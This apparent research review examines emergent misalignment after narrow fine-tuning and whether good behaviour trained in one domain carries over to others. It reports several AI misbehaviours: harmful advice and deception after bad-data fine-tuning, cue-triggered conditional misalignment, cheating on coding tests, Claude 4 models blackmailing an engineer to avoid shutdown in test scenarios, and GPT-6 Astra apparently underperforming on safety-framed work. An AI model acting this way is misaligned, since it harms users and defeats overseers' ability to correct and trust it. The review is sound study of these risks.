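With smaller amounts of the core added, the original model gave misaligned answers 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8% of the time. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. The core can therefore produce broad misalignment without fine-tuning.

Removing the core from the gradients barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in a matching run without the intervention. Gradients determine how the training algorithm adjusts each weight, so the intervention prevented certain weights from changing directly along the core. Training can apparently still activate the core through weight changes in other directions. The comparison with the activity experiment is not exact, because the gradient runs trained only two types of weight matrix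 and the activity runs trained seven.

The fall to zero is of limited use as a remedy, because the model with the core removed also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. It scored zero for giving such advice, compared with 90.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, and did not run a general test of its abilities. Removing the core after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so a trained model seems to have other ways to express it. All these results come from one model.

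The core is shared across domains, but it represents the kind of speaker rather than a reasoning procedure like the steps needed to diagnose an illness or choose an investment. Nadaf found it by changing who was supposed to be speaking while keeping every word of the answer the same.

### Different directions for advice and code

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues challenged the idea that all training data produces the same misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial training had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, close to the earlier results. The similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04, so these two were essentially unrelated.

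Removing the code-trained model's direction also failed to correct the medically trained model, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before any removal. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the code direction raised it to 15.28%. Some of this increase could come from general disruption, since the comparison did not include removing a random direction.

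Format seems to account for part of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. In a version of Qwen2.5, the directions from the original and rewritten medical datasets had a similarity of only 0.46. Either rewrite also reduced misalignment by about half on average. The medical, financial and sports datasets that produced such similar directions all consist of requests for advice, so the similarity of those directions probably overstates how much unrelated domains have in common.

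This conflicts less with Nadaf's result than it seems to, even though code was one of Nadaf's four domains. Nadaf measured how an unmodified model represents a reckless speaker, while Li and colleagues measured what separates good and bad answers in a model after fine-tuning. Domains can share a representation in the unmodified model even if some kinds of training change it differently from others.

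### Three shared attention heads

Models could also have similar directions but produce them with different parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir tested this in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

Researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activity towards the misalignment direction. They tested 368 heads and listed the five with the largest effects for each of three fine-tuned versions. Three heads were on all three lists, whereas three random lists of five would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

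Haseeb and Tahir then let each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the output of its top five heads with the original model's output.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads contribute to misalignment in all three models, though much of the medical model's misalignment does not depend on them. To test whether the heads have similar effects across models, the researchers transplanted their output between the fine-tuned models and measured the preference for fixed misaligned answers. On average, a transplant had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The medical model's output worked least well in the financial model.

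These transplants are stronger evidence that the heads share a function than their locations alone. But the final tests used only nine questions, and all three datasets consisted of advice, the format in which directions were already known to match. The three models also started from the same weights, so the shared heads may not appear in a different model. Haseeb and Tahir do not claim that the heads perform identical computations.

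Replacing the heads changed the number of correct answers on a 30-question mathematics test by at most one. This is weak evidence that the heads affect behaviour more than calculation. It doesn't show whether the models use a shared procedure to choose what harmful advice to give.

### Uneven spread across questions and behaviours

A disposition shared by every domain can still affect some questions more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues reported that a fine-tuned model could score 73 out of 100 for harmlessness on one question and 99 on another. The model's activity on the questions before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores, so the effect depends partly on how the original model represents each question.

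Li and colleagues found that models tended to give less harmful answers to questions that were less similar to the training data. They measured similarity by the distance between the original model's activity on a test question and its average activity on the training questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so individual answers are probably harder to predict.

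They take this as evidence against a general evil persona. When they instead instructed the original models to act evil, distance from the training data had no consistent relation to how harmful the answers were. This rules out a persona that fine-tuning switches on equally for every question, but not one that becomes more active on questions resembling the training data.

Misbehaviour also takes different forms. Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds, including deception, flattery, discrimination and abusive content, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each kind, they computed

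shift = (rate after training − rate before training) ÷ (1 − rate before training).

If a model deceives in 50% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the shift is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on the ability tests. The training method changed the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, so it may have had little effect on that model.

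The eight questions from the original experiment estimated the total shift in misbehaviour well, but not which kinds of misbehaviour it consisted of. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Two models can therefore seem equally misaligned on these questions even though one mostly deceives and the other mostly discriminates. A single shared disposition would not explain this difference.

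### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Some models misbehave only when a question resembles their training data. In the original experiment, the rate of misbehaviour for GPT-4o trained on insecure code rose from 20% to 65% when the questions included reminders of coding. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and found it in models that had passed the standard tests.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When users said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when users said they were bored on a road trip.

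The table gives results for models trained on insecure code. In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. In the last row, the cue was a statement that the user was preparing class materials.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
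| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row shows a limit of the best-known control from the original experiment. Giving a legitimate reason for writing insecure code prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but not on questions that resembled the training requests. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. The second row is more encouraging because further training on ordinary conversations left very little misalignment, even with the cue.

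Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which an instruction added during training makes the bad behaviour seem expected. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well without an instruction, but harmless instructions, such as a request to be truthful, could bring the misbehaviour back. The same instructions did not make the original model misbehave. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that triggers misbehaviour will look suspicious.

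In all these cases, a cue from a narrow context triggers broad misbehaviour. A model that responds to a coding cue writes bad code, but it also gives harmful advice and endorses extreme views on other subjects. The disposition is shared across subjects, while the context determines whether the model acts on it. A safety test that covers many subjects can therefore miss the problem if none of its questions resemble the harmful training data.

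### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice could teach it to give harmful answers either only about medicine or about every subject. Both behaviours fit the training data, which contain only medical questions. To learn the narrower behaviour, the model must also distinguish medicine from other subjects, and nothing in the data rewards it for doing so.

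Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training domain. They found the broad solution more efficient, meaning that a change of a given size improved the fit to the training data more, and more stable, meaning that the fit better survived small disturbances. They also produced the narrow solution, which had its own direction in the model's activity, so broad misalignment is the default but not inevitable.

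Zhang and colleagues tested whether different learning-rate schedules could limit the spread of misbehaviour when they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. On the larger sets of test questions, the biggest advantage was only about 2 to 5 points out of 100. This agrees with the argument, but the test was limited. It covered only one model and one dataset, and changing the learning rate does not reward good behaviour on other subjects.

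When a model is trained on harmless conversations as well as insecure code, misbehaving everywhere makes it worse at imitating the conversations. The next easiest solution may be conditional misalignment, in which the model learns from context when to misbehave but does not learn to limit the misbehaviour to code.

The persona core could explain why the broad solution is easy to learn, since strengthening something the model already has should take less training than building a new rule for one subject. But its role at the start of training may be small. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code increased this preference only about 7% more than the same code with an educational purpose, and a step on ordinary conversations increased it more than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on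 insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. In this model, the apparent intention behind the code measurably affected the first step but did not produce the difference in behaviour that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

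## Good behaviour trained in one domain and tested in others

If training on bad medical advice can make a model misbehave on many subjects, training on good medical advice might make it behave better on many subjects. This would help developers, who cannot train or test a model in every situation where people will use it. Before they had much evidence, alignment researchers disagreed about how far good behaviour would generalise, and experiments on language models have begun to test their arguments. In this section, a domain is the subject of a conversation or the setting in which a model acts, such as a chat or a task using software tools.

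### The dispute over abilities and alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that an AI system's abilities will generalise further than its alignment. He expects that some future system will become good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that the good behaviour it learned in training will then break down. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

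Soares's main reason is that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons have a simple common structure, as arithmetic does, so a system that learns them in some domains can use them in others. But this structure doesn't determine what the system tries to achieve, and nothing comparable moves its goals towards the ones its developers want. Better reasoning may even undo earlier training. For example, a system that has learned to let people switch it off might work out that it can't achieve its other goals once it is off.

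His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave people hunger and sexual desire because these led to more descendants. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex in order to have descendants.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, supports the same conclusion with an argument about feedback. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that most logarithms start with the digit 2. When code that depends on its answer fails, the model can trace the mistake and stop using the rule. But if training meant to make a model kind has also made it want people to depend on it, no failing program will show that this desire is wrong. The model may notice the desire, but it can only judge it by the values it already has.

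Beren Millidge argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He points out that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. People write about values constantly, so a model learns about them as part of its general knowledge of the world. Developers can often build a reward model, which scores answers during RL, by adding one small layer to a language model. Millidge takes this as a sign that the language model already contains most of what is needed. A system can also handle uncertainty about values by assuming that a doubtful outcome is bad, but no such simple rule would make it competent.

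Soares and Millidge make different assumptions about what domains share. Soares assumes that a system uses the same general reasoning everywhere, but that the good behaviour it learns in training consists of shallow habits. Millidge assumes that a system has broad knowledge of values that it can apply in any domain. Both could be right, because a model might know what people value in every domain but act on this knowledge in only some of them. Soares expects AI systems to answer moral questions well, but does not think this is much evidence of alignment. Millidge acknowledges that he does not fully understand how training instils values in a system that acts. They therefore disagree mostly about whether training makes a model act on its knowledge of values in general, or only in situations like those it was trained on.

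In a reply to Soares, one reader questions his assumption about reasoning, suggesting that thinking accurately about science and pursuing goals coherently might be separate skills, and that a system could learn the first long before the second. Such a system could make scientific discoveries without a strong incentive to resist being switched off. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems. If people keep correcting a system as it enters new domains, less depends on how well its earlier training generalises, though the reviewer is still mostly pessimistic.

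A small-scale experiment illustrates how the same skill can serve different goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents were then trained again with a different object. In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and the agents chose consistently between them even though nothing in the training determined which one they should choose. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the pairs they had set aside. Shape influenced the choices more than colour, and preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second. This fits Soares's view that training can leave a competent system's goal undetermined, but it also shows that the resulting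 goals can be predictable.

### Health conversations and tests outside health

The most direct test of whether good behaviour spreads is in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They used a language model to write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and willingness to accept correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

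The researchers trained two models by RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The training data were identical for 95% of that computation. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with ordinary RL data, while the other trained on health conversations in which it was rewarded for showing the beneficial traits. They then compared the models on 19 tests outside health. The table gives four of the results, and higher scores mean better behaviour.

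| Test | Ordinary RL | 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding general misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |

The health-trained model did better on 17 of the 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, but the one in the first row was not. The model did significantly worse on one test.

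The training was about medicine, but it rewarded broad traits such as honesty, and some of the tests measured honesty about code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a disposition can carry over from one subject to another, but weaker evidence that training one good disposition also produces others. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of the tests may depend on a common tendency to be honest, and regard this as part of their hypothesis.

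A model trained on conversations from 12 domains, including law, education and business, did better than the ordinary model on 44 of 53 tests, by an average of 9.1 points. Training without the health and science conversations still improved results on health tests, so behaviour seems to carry over from other domains to health as well as from health to other domains.

The reward matters more than the subject of the conversations. With the same multi-domain conversations, rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven of ten representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness significantly improved none. The researchers did not run this control for the health-only model, so the comparison supports the health result only indirectly.

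Some of the improvement comes from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the multi-domain model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the questions that neither model refused, and found an average gain of 11 points over 20 tests. Seven of these tests measure the trained traits directly, and the average gain on the other 13 is about 6 points. The gain is close to zero for deception in written reasoning and for scheming, which means secretly working against the developers' aims.

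Other results suggest that the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. On 16 tests based on real conversations with users, the multi-domain model gained an average of 3.6 points. In a separate set of tests, it cheated on impossible coding tasks about as often as the ordinary model did (49.7% and 47.3%). It also scored 4.7 points higher on GPQA, the science test, and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test, so some of the apparent improvement in behaviour may reflect greater ability.

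If a single disposition controlled most good behaviour, a model that did well on one alignment test should usually do well on others. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 tests, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 when the researchers accounted for general ability. Both figures are above chance, so the tests have something in common. Noise in the scores may explain some of the weakness, but correlations this low make one test a poor guide to most of the others.

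Training on beneficial traits may also limit emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the score for avoiding general misalignment fell by 8 points in a model with this training and by 36 points in a model that had not yet had any RL. Some of that difference might come from RL in general rather than from training on beneficial traits.

### Advice, principles and stories

Good behaviour can also fail to carry over when only the format changes. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to be safe mostly through chats, with almost no examples that involved software tools. In fictional test scenarios, these models sometimes used their tools to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. When they added descriptions of tools to the chats, misbehaviour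 in the tests fell substantially, even though the tools could not help with the users' requests.

They also compared several kinds of fine-tuning for Claude Sonnet 4. The first kind closely resembled the tests, in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The second used chats in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The table shows how often the models then misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

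| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of the right action had little effect unless the answers also explained the ethical reasons for it. The advice data worked as well as the best set of test-like dilemmas while using about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though it put the model in a different role and gave it no tools. The quality of the advice was essential. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehaviour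 rate was 19%.

The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in the audit. Such training can therefore make a test useless as a warning, because the model behaves better on the test but no differently elsewhere.

The advice still resembled the tests, because in both someone could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The experiment shows transfer from advising to acting, but the audit is better evidence of transfer to other kinds of behaviour.

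In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail, but this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later RL. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on how AI characters behave in its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a sabotage test when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems partly tied to the character it learned in safety training.

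### Stress tests of alignment midtraining

Alignment midtraining trains a model on such documents after pretraining but before fine-tuning. It is meant to teach the model the principles behind good behaviour, so that it can apply them where fine-tuning provides no examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different documents.

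In September 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how reliable this effect is. Their models had up to 110 billion weights and assigned ships to trade routes in a fictional world. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, while others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice, and the tests used cases in which the two led to different choices.

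GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter 90% of the time after midtraining on documents about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time after midtraining on documents about profit. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. In all three models for which the researchers report this comparison, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did.

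This reversal is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the fine-tuning examples fit both motives. Only the 164 replacements showed which motive to follow. The result shows that a few clear demonstrations can outweigh 190 million tokens of midtraining, but not that a little bad data would override thousands of clear demonstrations of good behaviour.

The charter model's answers in conversation hardly changed. They still showed knowledge of the rules and stated a preference for following them over making a profit about as often as before. A developer who tested the model only by asking about its values would have missed the change in its choices.

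Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. Their fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's rules, and only the midtraining documents covered the other two. Models followed the five demonstrated rules whether or not they had been trained on the documents. For the other two, training on the documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the rules from 19% to 53%, and that of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without giving examples of dispatchers following them.

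The method of fine-tuning also matters. In a version of Gemma 4, reading about the charter made the model 34 points more likely to follow it after SFT, but only 8 points more likely after RL in which the model answered without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then chose the more profitable ship anyway. The model could apply its knowledge of the rules but did not act on it, which is a clear example of the gap at the centre of the dispute between Soares and Millidge.

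The test may underestimate how well midtraining works for ordinary values. A model's earlier training data includes many texts about honesty and kindness, but the fictional charter appears only in midtraining. The persona core that Nadaf found in an unmodified model suggests that fine-tuning on familiar values could build on representations that already affect the model's behaviour across many subjects. Baines and colleagues also used a simplified training process and acknowledge that AI companies may do midtraining differently.

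### Narrow changes in Claude and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's interpretability team, which has access to the company's own training, also reports limited transfer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote on the team's behalf that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment in a statement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But Lindsey was writing seven months after Anthropic's own study, *Teaching Claude Why*, and his assessment suggests that the success of the advice data is not typical.

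OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a task's stated purpose can affect how well a model performs it. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on AI capabilities. Since the tasks were matched, a lack of coding skill is unlikely to explain the difference. The model apparently used less of its ability when the work was framed as safety research. A coding test that never mentions safety research would therefore overestimate how much useful safety work the model does.

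### Predicting where training will carry over

If training carries over unevenly, developers will want to predict where it will have an effect. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between values rather than between subjects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, using either supervised fine-tuning or pairs of answers in which one followed the value better.

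They then presented each model with situations in which two values called for different actions. If a is the model's score for a value before training on another value, and a′ is its score afterwards, the transfer is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

For example, if training on fairness raises the score for honesty from 0.6 to 0.7, the transfer is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If it lowers the score to 0.45, the transfer is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25.

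Liu and colleagues tried to predict these figures from how similar the values are. One method compared written descriptions of the values. Others compared the model's activity. For instance, they used answers that support a value and answers that oppose it to compute a direction for that value, much like the refusal direction.

Similarity between the descriptions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with actual transfer, so a developer can learn almost nothing from it about whether training on one value will promote the other. The best methods based on the model's internal activity reached 0.45. The maximum for any measure that treats similarity as mutual is about 0.89, because training on fairness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects fairness. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, so these methods could help a developer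 choose which values to test first but could not replace the tests.

The models seem to organise values in similar ways. Liu and colleagues measured how similar each model's representations of the values were to one another, and these patterns of similarity had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 random sets of six values. Models trained on sets with more similar representations kept to their values better after the researchers inserted a message into the conversation that violated those values (correlation 0.43). The similarity of the values' descriptions did not reliably predict this.

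These results are about which value a model favours when two conflict. They do not show whether honesty learned in medicine will carry over to accounting, since that involves one value in two subjects. Researchers could test that case with the same method by comparing a model's activity on honest and dishonest answers in each subject.

### What a safety test in one domain supports

A general conclusion about a model's behaviour requires a lot of testing if we assume nothing about shared mechanisms. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate how much in *Alignment via Generalization*. They treat the intended behaviour as a large population of requirements, each with its own situations, measure of failure and acceptable limit. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs and another to avoid rare hazards. They then ask how far a model's success on the training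 requirements overstates its success on the whole population.

For each requirement, they take the amount by which the model exceeds the limit and square it. They average these squares over the training requirements and over the population, and the difference between the two averages is the gap. To estimate the gap to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

new requirements at random and test 1/ε examples of each, along with an equal amount of testing on the training requirements. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, this means 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples each. Ten thousand questions about one requirement would not be a substitute, because they would reveal nothing about the others. The calculation also assumes that someone can define the whole population of requirements and sample from it fairly, which is doubtful for the uses of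 a general-purpose model.

A test in one domain can support a wider conclusion only if there is reason to think that behaviour in other domains has the same cause. Suppose a model reliably admits its mistakes when it answers medical questions. If the same disposition makes it honest in every domain, the medical result is evidence that it will also admit mistakes it makes in a company's accounts. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results make it reasonable to assume a shared disposition for some traits and subjects. The evidence is weaker if the format changes as well, since the safety training of the Claude 4 models did not carry over reliably from chats to tool use. Even a shared disposition may depend on cues that the medical test leaves out.

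If a model has separate dispositions for medicine and accounting, testing it on medicine gives evidence only about its behaviour in medicine. Developers would have to test each domain separately, just as they can't assume that a model that refuses requests in English will refuse the same requests in Tajik.

The riskiest case is a shared ability with separate dispositions, because the ability carries over to new domains and the good behaviour does not. A model that can find subtle errors in a medical study may also be able to find weaknesses in a company's financial controls, but its honesty about the study would not show whether it would report those weaknesses or exploit them. Evidence about its abilities would apply widely, while evidence about its behaviour would apply only in the domains tested. Poor performance would also be hard to interpret, because the model might not be using an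 ability it has, as was apparently the case with GPT-6 Astra in safety research.

Developers can find out which case applies to a trait by keeping whole domains and formats out of training and then testing the trait in them. The tests should measure what the model does as well as what it says about its values, because the model that read about the charter kept endorsing it after it had mostly stopped following it.
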